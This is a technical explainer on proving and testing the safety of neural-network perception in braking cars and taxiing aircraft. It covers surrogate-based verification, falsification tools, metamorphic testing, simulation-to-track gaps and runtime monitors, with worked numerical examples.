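The equations for the simulated car suggest that the network cannot affect the outcome in many of the grid's cells. The car slows at 2.53 m/s² without braking and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. From 15 m/s, it therefore needs at least 14.2 m to stop, and it stops within 44.5 m whatever the network returns. The same calculation over the whole grid gives an unavoidable collision from about 32 per cent of the starting states and a safe stop without braking from about 39 per cent. The network can affect the outcome in the remaining 30 per cent or so.

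By this estimate, roughly 2,700 of the 6,536 verified cells required a proof about the network. That is still a considerable achievement, because those cells contain infinitely many states and the proof holds for every sequence of latents. It therefore covers errors that persist from frame to frame, whereas the simpler probability models treat errors in different frames as independent. In the colour version, where the latent is the sun's altitude, the proofs also cover abrupt changes in altitude between frames, which makes them harder than necessary.

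#### Small images and simple networks

An image of 32 by 32 pixels shows very little. With a 90-degree field of view and no cropping, a car 1.8 m wide would be about one pixel wide at 30 m. Akinwande and colleagues crop their frames first, which makes the obstacle larger, but a full camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 still has about 2,000 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 image.

The design of the perception network also matters. The original colour benchmark uses attention, which lets a network relate any part of an image to any other and which many current vision models rely on. Verifiers do not yet have efficient bounds for attention, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced the perception network with a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the image. They also measured how many cells they could verify in 10 GPU-hours with each design.

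| Perception network | Parameters | Average error in distance | Cells verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 |

The most accurate network was the hardest to verify, at about one GPU-hour per cell. A developer who chooses a network because it is easy to verify may therefore get larger distance errors.

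### From the surrogate to the real camera

A proof about a surrogate covers the images the surrogate can generate. It would carry over to the camera if those included every image the camera can take, but no current surrogate comes close. Even with the correct sun altitude, the colour world model has an average pixel error of 0.118, or about 30 of 255 brightness levels. Its reference images also came from a simulator, which itself differs from a real road.

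Geng, Li and colleagues require only that the controller's command for the drawn image be close to its command for the real one, so the two images do not have to match exactly. An engineer could measure the remaining difference and allow for it in the proof. Suppose a verifier proved that the braking car's module never overestimates the distance by more than 4 m on any image from the surrogate. Suppose also that in recorded approaches, the estimates from real images exceeded those from the surrogate by at most 2 m. The total overestimate would then be at most 6 m, within the 6.75 m that the car tolerates if the module never misses a frame. Conformal prediction, applied to whole approaches, could turn the measured 2 m into a bound that holds with a stated probability.

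An engineer who has real images with known distances can measure the overestimate directly and use it in a perception contract, without a surrogate or 1,000 GPU-hours. The surrogate helps most if the network's errors vary sharply between neighbouring states while the difference between the surrogate and the camera varies slowly. The verifier can then find errors between the recorded distances, and a modest number of recordings is enough to measure the difference. Nobody has shown that this difference varies slowly, and it might not in glare, for example. Verifying a surrogate can also help testers, because a collision in a falsified cell comes with a starting distance, a speed and a sun altitude that they can try to reproduce with a real car.

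Computer vision researchers are probably best placed to narrow the gap, because they study what an image depends on besides the state. The sun's altitude is one such factor, but fog, a wet road, a dirty lens and the camera's automatic exposure also change the image, and each would need its own latent with a measured range. Every added latent enlarges the set of images the verifier must bound, so control engineers would have to identify the states in which the extra variation matters. The world models have so far learned only from simulated frames, but Akinwande and colleagues plan to train them on images from real cameras.

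## How does testing find dangerous perception failures, and do they occur on the road?

A single run in which the car hits the obstacle disproves the claim that it always stops. Testers can look for such a run using the full-size network, the actual controller and images from a simulator, without bounding the network's output over every possible image. Because collisions may be rare, researchers automate the search, which they call falsification.

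### A score for near misses

If a search program only records whether each simulated run ended in a collision, a thousand safe runs give it no basis for choosing the next one. Falsification tools therefore give each run a score, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. (Researchers call this score "robustness", but it differs from a network's robustness to small changes in an image.) For a requirement in temporal logic, a few rules determine the score:

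- For "the distance is greater than zero", the score at any moment is the distance itself.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two scores.
- For "not A", it is the score of A with the opposite sign.
- For "always A", it is the lowest score of A at any time during the run.
- For "A at some point", it is the highest.

For the braking car, a convenient score is the distance left to the obstacle when the car stops. If the car hits the obstacle, the score is negative, and its size is the extra distance the car would have needed to stop. With perfect perception the score is 7.5 m. Each miss from 30 m onwards lowers it by 0.75 m, so six misses in a row give 3 m and eleven give −0.75 m. A program that finds a scene with six misses can try similar scenes and keep those that score lower.

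The score helps only if it falls gradually. Suppose the module detects the obstacle at 30 m in every scene except one unusual combination of light and background. Every other scene scores 7.5 m, so the program can only guess. A tester could include the module's confidence in the score, since confidence might fall before the first miss.

### Searching scenes instead of pixels

A search also needs a manageable set of cases. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, point out that a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 values. Most of these look like noise. Dreossi and colleagues instead search over a few features of the scene, such as the obstacle's position and the brightness, and use software to generate the image for each choice.

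A program can pick these features at random or spread its choices evenly. The Halton sequence, for example, spreads the values of a feature between 0 and 1 by trying 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on, filling the gaps. Other methods use the scores of earlier runs. Cross-entropy sampling, for instance, draws a batch of scenes, keeps those with the lowest scores and draws the next batch from a distribution closer to them.

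### Finding where an error would matter

Many perception errors cannot cause a collision, so searching all scenes for errors wastes time. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia first find the states in which an error could matter:

1. They simulate the car from many starting speeds and distances with an imaginary classifier that is always right. Any collision that still happens is not the classifier's fault.
2. They repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
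3. They keep the starting states from which the car is safe in the first case and crashes in the second. They call this the region of uncertainty.
4. They generate pictures that match these states and look for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. They run the complete system with these pictures. If it does not crash, they update the region and continue until they find a collision or run out of time.

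For the braking car, this would limit the search to pictures taken between 30 m and 22.5 m, the only range where a miss matters.

Their main case was a simulated emergency braking system whose radar measured distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, it relied on a camera and an image classifier to warn of an obstacle. The car started at up to 40 mph and up to 60 m from a stationary car. To find errors, they drew a car on a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran two well-known classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 such pictures and fitted a simple function to the results to estimate where each classifier was likely to fail. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

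| Starting speed | Starting distance | Obstacle's place in the picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle | −24.60 (collision) |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle | −23.86 (collision) |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Right | 9.09 (safe) |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Middle | −24.38 (collision) |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Left | 12.41 (safe) |

Moving the obstacle to one side prevented the collision because AlexNet then recognised it. Other errors were harmless. The car stopped in time despite the error when it started at 28 mph, 50 m from the obstacle. Inception-v3 missed a car 4.88 m away, but at that distance the system used radar and ignored the classifier.

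In a second case, a network that detected cows on the road in a driving simulator was right on 95 per cent of its validation images. The team varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, found a cluster of errors and ran simulations with images from that cluster. The car hit the cow in most of these simulations.

The region of uncertainty can leave out dangerous states. An always-wrong classifier is the worst case for a car that brakes at the first detection, but not for every system. A state can be safe with a perfect classifier and with an always-wrong one, yet unsafe with one whose labels keep changing. In Tempe, the danger came partly from changing labels, and a constant wrong label would not have had the same effect.

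### A language for scenes

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that combines these steps. The user describes the possible scenes and the requirement. VerifAI chooses scenes, runs them in a simulator, scores each run and stores the failures in a table, which it can analyse for common features. It treats the simulator and the system under test as black boxes, so it also works with a network whose parameters are secret.

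Users can describe the scenes in Scenic, a programming language whose programs define probability distributions over scenes. One line can place a car anywhere along the middle of a lane, and another can place a second car 5 to 8 m behind it. The team used such a program to recreate a crash in Tempe in March 2017, a year before the fatal one. A human driver turning left hit a self-driving car, and two lanes of stopped traffic hid each car from the other. By varying the starting positions, the team could work out how early a warning from the intersection would have to reach the self-driving car.

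In another test, a car had to change lanes to avoid some traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. VerifAI could vary the positions, the broken-down vehicle's colour, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network did not detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed into the vehicle.

*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) extended this work by adding support for Scenic programs that also describe how cars and pedestrians behave over time.

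#### Boeing's taxiing system in a flight simulator

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied VerifAI to TaxiNet in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. Boeing's engineers supplied the network without telling the university team which images they had trained it on, so the team did not know what the training might have missed. The X-Plane flight simulator generated the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion.

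Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because the tests started up to 8 m away from it, the team instead required the aircraft to come within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The score is 1.5 m minus the largest deviation after a chosen moment in the first 10 seconds, using the moment that gives the highest score. If the largest deviation after that moment is 0.9 m, the score is 0.6 m.

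The Scenic program varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the cloud type (one of six), the amount of rain, and the aircraft's position and heading. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2 per cent, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent. These figures depend on how the program sampled the scenes, so they are not estimates of how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport.

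The table of runs helped to find the causes. TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also steered the aircraft off the runway in runs that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings are interrupted.

A third, less obvious problem appeared on clear afternoons, when performance rose and fell with the time of day although the images were bright. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image in those hours and that clouds made it much fainter. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They then repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the errors came from the network and not the controller.

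Few other methods can establish causes this directly, since nobody can switch off shadows at a real airport.

#### Scenarios from a traffic handbook

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to turn rules from the Texas driver's handbook into test scenarios for the CARLA simulator, and checked its output in several stages because such models can make things up. In these scenarios, one open driving system did not stop at a stop sign, another hit the car ahead, and a third did not respond to a pedestrian crossing the road. The systems' developers used the recorded data to trace the causes. Handbook rules are a good source of requirements for how a driver should behave, but they are little help in identifying which shadows or backgrounds might cause a network to make errors.

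### Relations instead of correct answers

Unlike a simulated image, a photograph has a known correct answer only if someone has labelled it. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for labels by comparing outputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether it does. For example, adding rain to a photograph of the road should not change the estimated distance to an obstacle, and mirroring the photograph should move an obstacle detected on the left to the right.

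Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, used the idea to test networks that find traffic lights in photographs and report their colour. For a network m and a change τ to an image i, they use two relations:

m(τ(i)) = m(i), for changes in weather or camera

m(τ(i)) = τ(m(i)), for changes to the traffic lights themselves

By the first relation, fog must not change the network's answer. By the second, if an editing program turns a red light green, the answer must change from red to green. They used twelve changes in all:

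- rain, snow, fog and lens flare
- overexposure, underexposure and motion blur
- changing a light's colour, moving it, adding another, rotating it and making it smaller

They took 36,265 images from LISA, a Californian dataset, and 10,300 from the Bosch dataset, and trained four detection networks on part of each. They then compared the networks' mean average precision on the original and altered test images, averaging over the states of the lights and over several standards for how closely a box must fit.

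| Detector (LISA images) | Original images | Altered images | Gain on altered images after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.422 | 57.1% |
| YOLOX | 0.624 | 0.426 | 71.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.459 | 0.212 | 115.5% |
| SSD | 0.315 | 0.168 | 76.8% |

Over both datasets, the score fell by 39.8 per cent on average. Rotated lights caused the largest drop, 63.9 per cent. Motion blur caused a drop of 63.5 per cent, and smaller lights 17.1 per cent. The errors included missed lights, wrong colours and car tail lights that a network reported as traffic lights.

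Lu and colleagues measure failures by this drop and do not count the images on which a relation fails. Their result therefore does not show how often a network reads red as green, which is far more dangerous than reading green as red. The program adjusts the original photographs' labels to fit each change, and the score uses these labels. This is a stricter check than only comparing outputs, because a network can pass that comparison by making the same mistake on the original and changed photographs.

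A relation can also be too strict. Two people inspected the altered LISA images, with a third to settle disagreements, and judged 27.9 per cent unnatural on average. In many of the snow and fog images, a person could no longer see the traffic light, so failing to find it there is not a fault. The experiments of Hu and colleagues on how much frost or blur people tolerate could be used to set a sensible limit for such changes. Whether a rotated light matters depends on the operational design domain, since only some regions mount their lights horizontally.

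Altered photographs also do not reproduce the complex scenarios that developers want to test. Lou and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on testing driving systems and found that their methods covered only simple changes to images.

### What to count as coverage

A tester who stops after 4,000 runs needs some measure of what those runs covered. Neural coverage is easy to compute, but Zheng and colleagues argue that it does not reliably help testers find more faults.

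Coverage of scene features is easier to interpret. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia measure it by discrepancy. This is the largest difference, over all box-shaped parts of the feature space, between the share of tests that fall in the box and the share of the space that the box takes up. If dusk makes up a quarter of the range of light conditions but only 5 per cent of the tests take place at dusk, the discrepancy is at least 0.20. Choosing tests with the Halton sequence keeps the discrepancy low. A low value means only that the tests are spread evenly over the features someone has listed.

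Some faults appear only under a particular combination of conditions. TaxiNet's shadow problem occurred only on clear afternoons, and the cones were missed only when an orange vehicle was behind them. Tests that include every cloud type and every hour could still miss the shadow problem if all the afternoon tests were cloudy. Testers can therefore count the combinations of conditions that their tests cover.

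Suppose a tester divides TaxiNet's scenes into 6 cloud types, 12 hours, 20 stretches of runway and 16 sideways positions. This gives 23,040 combinations, so 4,000 runs cover at most 17 per cent of them. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests, because one test covers several pairs. It takes at least 320, the number of ways to combine a runway stretch with a sideways position.

These cases suggest that counting pairs of scene features is worthwhile, but they don't show whether test sets with high coverage find more faults than those with low coverage. Zheng and colleagues (2024) also note that searches guided by a score do not guarantee coverage. They describe a plan to learn a finite-state model of the system's behaviour from simulator runs, then test until the runs have visited the model's states. This would give a definite figure for how much remains untested, though the figure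 would be only as good as the learned model.

### From the simulator to a test track

All these searches rely on the simulator. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) describes two questions that earlier researchers proposed for judging whether simulated accidents are informative about real ones. The first is how perception on rendered scenes compares with perception on real ones. The second is how the effect of the controller's commands in the simulator compares with their effect on a real vehicle. A simulator can do well on one and badly on the other. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, lists more possible differences between simulation and reality, including the behaviour of other road users and the car's estimate of its own position.

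The direct approach is to run the same test in simulation and on a real track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Apollo. They scanned part of a test site in California with lidar and cameras to build a detailed copy in a simulator. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Scenic varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. The car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian, measured between their centres.

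VerifAI generated 1,294 simulated tests, and about 2 per cent broke the requirement. The team chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track, with a motor-driven dummy as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The outcome matched the simulator's prediction in 62.5 per cent of the runs it predicted would be unsafe and 93.3 per cent of those it predicted would be safe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy.

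With so few runs, the rate of 5 out of 8 is uncertain. If the runs were independent, its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 24 to 91 per cent. But if the simulator's predictions had been no better than chance, the unsafe runs would have been this concentrated in the two predicted cases less than 1 per cent of the time. The simulator therefore helped to choose tests worth running, which is useful because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and calibrate the equipment, and each run took another 10 to 15 minutes.

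Simulation was much worse at predicting what would happen in a particular run. In one case, the car kept 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but only 1.94 m on the track. In another, the distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five track runs of the same test. Fremont and colleagues took the pedestrian's actual movements from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The worst deviation between two paths, in metres or seconds, was between 5 and 11 for a track run and its simulations, but between 1 and 4 among the simulations themselves. They conclude that the simulator is not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

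The study also provides little evidence about perception. After replaying the data from the six unsafe track runs, the team attributed four to planning, mostly because Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking her. They attributed one to a wrong prediction of her path and the last, the collision, to perception, because Apollo failed to detect her for at least a second. Two runs of the same situation can both be unsafe for different reasons. Apollo also used lidar to find obstacles, so the study did not test whether a camera network that fails on rendered images also fails on the corresponding real ones.

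*Mind the Gap!* (2021) ran the same self-driving tests on a small physical car and on its digital copy. Even with a faithful copy, some differences between the two were serious enough to threaten conclusions drawn from simulation alone. Some test configurations had the same outcome on both. For others, the network's uncertainty in the simulator helped to predict the physical car's behavior, so a tester could use it to choose which tests to repeat on the physical car.

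### Narrowing the gap

Rerunning each failure in a second simulator is a cheaper check than building a track test. A failure caused by how one simulator draws shadows is unlikely to recur in another. Suppose a search finds 100 failures, of which 60 would also occur on a real road, and the second simulator reproduces 80 per cent of those 60 and 30 per cent of the other 40. Keeping only the reproduced failures leaves 48 real and 12 false ones, which raises the share of real failures from 60 to 80 per cent but discards 12 real ones. A second simulator also doesn't help with anything that both simulators leave out, such as dirt on the lens.

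Another approach is to make the images more realistic by redrawing a simulator's frames in the style of photographs with an image-translation network, while the simulator continues to supply the motion. But the network can also change the content. If it blurs a distant obstacle into the road, the label still marks an obstacle there, and the test wrongly counts a miss against the perception module.

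Newer simulators start from recordings. Some use neural rendering, such as Gaussian splatting, to draw a recorded place from new positions. Learned world models generate the next images from the current ones and the car's commands. These methods mostly address the first question, how drawn scenes compare with natural ones. The brakes, tyres and road still need a separate model, unless the network has also learned how they behave, in which case someone has to check what it learned.

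If a human driver recorded the approach to the obstacle, braking at 30 m and stopping at 7.5 m, a reconstruction could supply the views that a car still travelling at full speed would receive down to 7.5 m. It would have to extrapolate if that car got any closer or swerved into the next lane. The images are therefore likely to be least reliable in the runs that differ most from ordinary driving, which are the runs that a falsification program looks for.

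These improvements should be judged in the same way as track tests, by how often failures found in the simulator recur on a physical vehicle and how often the vehicle fails where the simulator predicted safety. A more realistic appearance does not establish either rate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* separates studies that measure the gap from those that try to reduce it, because the two support different claims.

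### When a search finds nothing

If a share p of all scenes cause a collision, n independent random tests miss all of those scenes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 per cent, as in the pedestrian scenario, 100 tests would miss them all 13 per cent of the time. If p is one in 10,000, even 4,000 tests would miss them all two times out of three.

Conversely, if 4,000 random tests produce no failure, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one scene in 1,300 fails. The calculation is the same as for accident-free miles. The result applies to scenes drawn from the Scenic program and shown by the simulator. To estimate the failure rate on the road, the developer would also need to know how often each scene occurs there and how well the simulator matches real conditions.

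Even this calculation doesn't work for a guided search, because its tests depend on each other, but such a search may still be much better at finding failures. A tester can check this by planting a fault, such as making the detector ignore orange vehicles, and seeing whether the search finds it. Boeing's decision to withhold the training data served a similar purpose, although nobody had planted the gaps that the team found.

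A search cannot find faults that depend on features missing from its list, however long it runs. TaxiNet's scenes, for example, had no other aircraft and no snow. The team originally included tyre marks but dropped them when tests showed they made almost no difference.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia say that one cannot expect a search to prove systems this complex correct. But they think the same division of work would yield a proof if a verifier could prove the system safe outside the region of uncertainty and the analysis of the network could cover that region completely instead of sampling it. The verifiers that bound images from a surrogate are an attempt at the second part, for small networks.

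### Using the failures

The most common use of a failure is to retrain the network. The TaxiNet team did this with training sets the same size as Boeing's, so any gain came from the choice of images, not their number. They tested each new network in about 4,000 runs.

| Images used for training | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
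| Evenly spread scenes from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the runway crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from variety. The time of day stopped mattering, and the aircraft left the runway much less often once the scenes were spread evenly. The extra scenes helped at the crossing, but the aircraft still strayed by several metres there. It also did worse than before along the rest of the runway.

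Adding the failures themselves worked less well. The team took the network trained on random scenes and continued training it with 20 per cent more images. With more random scenes, it met the requirement in 85 per cent of runs. With images from a distribution that cross-entropy sampling had concentrated on failures, it stayed at 82 per cent. With images of the runway crossing only, it fell to 73 per cent. Feeding every failure back into training can therefore make the system worse, so a developer has to test it again on everything, not just on the scenes where it failed.

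The retrained networks were also tested on scenes from the same program that had supplied their training images. Similarly, the traffic light networks were tested on images with the same alterations as those used to retrain them. Their scores on these images rose by 67.5 per cent on average after retraining, but their scores on the original photographs barely changed. Neither result shows that the networks would do better at another airport or in real fog.

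A failure found in testing can also help engineers correct a contract or save them work on a proof. Suppose a search finds that the braking car's module estimates the distance to an obstacle as 35 m in low sun when the obstacle is 26 m away. The estimate is 1.35 times the true distance, which exceeds the contract's limit of 1.2. Raising the limit would not help, because the car can tolerate a factor of at most 1.29. The engineers have to improve the module, exclude low sun from the operational design domain or make the controller brake earlier. If the estimate had been 32 m, a factor of 1.23, they could have raised the limit to 1.25 and repeated the proof, and the car would still have been safe.

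## How long do the results hold once the system is deployed?

Suppose developers calibrated the braking car's perception contract on dry summer roads in one city. A customer then drives the car in another country in November, a garage fits a slightly different camera, and the manufacturer installs a retrained network. Each change can alter the module's errors, so the contract's proof may no longer apply to the car.

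Developers can test whether an existing model fits a new environment before they deploy the car there. They can also monitor the car while it drives, and design it to act cautiously when its perception is in doubt.

### Checking a model against a new environment

In the Markov chains for the taxiing aircraft, each perception error had a single probability. Peper and colleagues give each error a range of probabilities instead, in four steps:

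1. They divide the possible states into cells, place the system in each cell many times and count how often the perception module returns each estimate.
2. They turn each count into a confidence interval for the true probability.
3. For each cell and estimate, they use the controller and the physics to work out which cells the system can reach next.
4. A model checker finds the lowest probability of meeting the requirement that is consistent with all this.

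The first three steps produce an interval Markov decision process. Unlike a Markov chain, it has ranges of probabilities and can leave the next state open. For example, with cells 1 m long, a car 24.9 m from the obstacle is still in its cell one frame later, but a car that starts in the same cell at 24.5 m has left it. The model checker uses the worse case.

Next, the developer collects data in the new environment. If the braking car's module originally missed the obstacle in 10 of 100 frames in one cell, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its miss rate is 4.9 to 17.6 per cent. The method first treats every miss rate in the new environment as equally likely, then updates these probabilities with the new frames using Bayes' rule. It then calculates the probability that the new miss rate lies inside the old interval.

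| New frames | Misses | Probability that the new miss rate lies inside the old interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 97% |
| 20 | 2 | 66% |
| 100 | 25 | 3% |

The second row has the same share of misses as the first but a much lower probability, because a result from only 20 frames is consistent with many other miss rates. A low probability can therefore mean that the environment is different or that the developer has too little data.

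The safety guarantee itself holds only with a certain probability. Suppose the model checker finds that a run meets the requirement with probability at least 0.99 for any error rates inside the intervals, and the new data give a 0.9 probability that the error rates lie inside them. The developer can then be 90 per cent sure that the system is at least 99 per cent safe. The method guarantees nothing if the error rates lie outside the intervals, so the overall probability of a safe run may be as low as 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89.

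#### A synthetic task and a mountain car

Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that must reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The agent knows its own position but gets a noisy estimate of the target's. From ten starting points, the guaranteed probability of success was between 0.69 and 0.84. They then shifted the estimates by a fixed offset to imitate new environments.

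| Environment | Success rate | Probability that the environment fits the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Offset of 2.45 units | 50.5% | 0.0000 |
| Offset of 3.00 units | 2.5% | 0.0000 |

All ten shifted environments scored zero, so the method clearly separated them from the unchanged one. But they were easy cases, because the agent already failed about half the time at the smallest offset. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they could not classify those environments conclusively. A developer would probably need the most help with the environments they left out.

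The probabilities in the table are medians over all cells, but the theorem behind the guarantee covers a stricter version that uses the worst cell. Peper and colleagues found that version uninformative because some cells contain very little data. For the braking car, a median over every distance up to 100 m could look good even if the module had become much worse between 30 m and 22.5 m.

Their other case was the Mountain Car task with noisy images. From two starting states, the model checker found a probability of at least 0.9991 that the car would reach the top of the hill, but in both states the car is already near the top and moving fast. By the task's standard equations, it arrives within four steps even under full reverse throttle, so the perception network could not have changed the outcome. This case also did not include a shifted environment.

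#### Errors that persist

The model draws new environment conditions at every step, so it cannot represent an error that lasts for a whole approach. Suppose the braking car's module never detects one kind of obstacle that makes up a tenth of the total. The miss rate is then 10 per cent at every distance, which is within the interval above. Even with a miss rate of 17.6 per cent, the model predicts about one collision in 200 million approaches, but the real car crashes in one approach out of ten. Adding the previous frame's result to the state would need more data, and Peper and colleagues already list the size of the models and the number of samples as limitations.

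### Unusual images and dangerous errors

Tests before deployment cannot cover every condition the car will meet, so developers also add runtime monitors, programs that look for signs of trouble during operation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues sort these monitors into three kinds and build one of each for a network that finds runways in camera images.

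| Monitor | What it checks in the runway system | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether the aircraft's position and orientation, from other sensors, suit a landing | Fog or blur in the image |
| Out-of-distribution | Whether the image's brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges are typical of the training images | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
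| Out-of-model-scope | Whether the network's internal values for a detected runway resemble those for correct detections | Objects the network does not detect at all |

The last gap matters less for runway detection, because a runway should be in view during landing, whereas a car's braking system can't assume that the object it must detect is in view. Dario and colleagues also found that only 64 per cent of the original training images fell within the landing conditions they had specified, so the training data and the declared domain can differ considerably.

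Out-of-distribution detectors flag images unlike the training data, but an unusual image doesn't always cause an error. Snow on the trees beside the road may be absent from the training data without affecting the network's estimate of the distance to a car ahead, and the network may miss a grey car on an ordinary grey day. An error may also be harmless, such as a miss at 60 m for the braking car.

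*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) evaluates how well out-of-distribution methods, which detect unusual images, predict a detector's errors. The researchers ran a common object detector on everyday photographs and called a photograph unsafe if the detector missed at least one person in it. Their score is the probability that a monitor rates a random unsafe photograph as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Three out-of-distribution methods scored between 52.5 and 54.3 per cent. A monitor trained to predict the detector's failures scored 92.9 per cent. It compares the detector's internal values with a description of the image from a second, general-purpose vision network.

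At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the photographs that this monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 per cent in all photographs. It still missed about 15 in 100 people in the accepted photographs, with no alarm from the monitor. On photographs of rain, snow and fog, the detection rate rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The out-of-distribution methods did better on cartoons, sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of image, where the best of them scored 68.9 per cent. Unfamiliar style often causes errors in such images, so these methods are most useful for large shifts.

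The comparison favours the trained monitor, because it learned from examples of the detector's failures and the three other methods did not. The monitor also has to run a second large network on each image. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the resulting delay, which would use up part of the braking car's error budget.

### How many false alarms a car can live with

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a monitor checking 20 camera frames per second would raise 720 false alarms an hour. *TERMon* (2026), which describes a monitor built into hardware, found that even at this rate its statistics could not reliably detect single unfamiliar images. Changes in contrast were the main exception.

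Counting alarms over time can warn a driver about a lasting problem such as fog, but not about one obstacle that the network fails to recognise. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 1 per cent of normal frames and 5 per cent of foggy ones. Over 50 seconds, or 1,000 frames, it would raise about 10 alarms in normal conditions and 50 in fog, which is an easy difference to detect. In the 11 frames between 30 m and 22.5 m, the expected counts are 0.1 and 0.6, so counting is almost useless.

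Some studies measure alarms per run or scenario instead. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor caught 29 of 31 failures that the perception system had not reported and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 21 per cent and the false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 per cent, or one false alarm in 28 scenarios. That may be too many if the car responds by braking hard on a clear motorway.

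A monitor can check an assumption behind a proof as well as the image. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for barrier certificates, functions that show a system stays away from unsafe states. The method limits the probability of any false alarm during a run. When the certificate was valid, two versions of the method raised false alarms in 11.4 and 3.5 per cent of runs from the worst starting state, below the limit the designers had set.

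The braking car cannot check its contract directly because it has no true distance to compare against. But its wheel sensors measure 0.75 m of travel per frame, so the estimated distance to a stationary obstacle should fall by the same amount. If the module overestimates by a factor of 1.4, the estimate falls by 1.05 m per frame instead, or 21 m over 20 frames in which the car travels 15 m. An approaching obstacle would cause the same pattern, but braking earlier is sensible in both cases. The check would miss a module that always adds 8 m, because its estimates fall at the right rate.

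### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if the car can respond safely. Zheng and colleagues would add a monitor and a simple backup controller to a learned model, as in the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a monitor that decides when to switch from the high-performance controller, which has no safety guarantee, to the safe one. The monitor bases this decision on the machine's state and, in versions such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), also on the action that the high-performance controller proposes.

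For the braking car, the safe controller could brake fully, and the monitor would have to switch to it by 23.25 m, one frame before the 22.5 m point. If the learned perception works, the car brakes at 30 m and the monitor never has to intervene.

The safe controller's guarantee limits the learned controller's freedom. For the guarantee to hold on wet roads, where the car needs 31.9 m, the monitor would have to switch at about 32.6 m, so it would take over on every approach, even on a dry road with perfect perception. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that works out at runtime which states are safe in the current context and switches between several safe controllers. A car that could measure its grip could switch at 23.25 m on dry roads and 32.6 m on wet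 ones.

All this assumes that the monitor has the correct distance. If it uses the same network as the learned controller, or a copy of it, it will miss the same obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes this problem of faults shared by identical copies, and moves the architecture from the controller to perception, where the learned and safety parts can cooperate. The braking car could use a simple lidar program that looks for anything solid in the lane without classifying it. Such a program may react to spray or a plastic bag, so the unnecessary braking would have to be acceptable.

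### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Miao and colleagues keep the original controller and change the estimate it receives. They invert the perception contract to get, for each estimate, all the true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as though the car were in the riskiest of these states.

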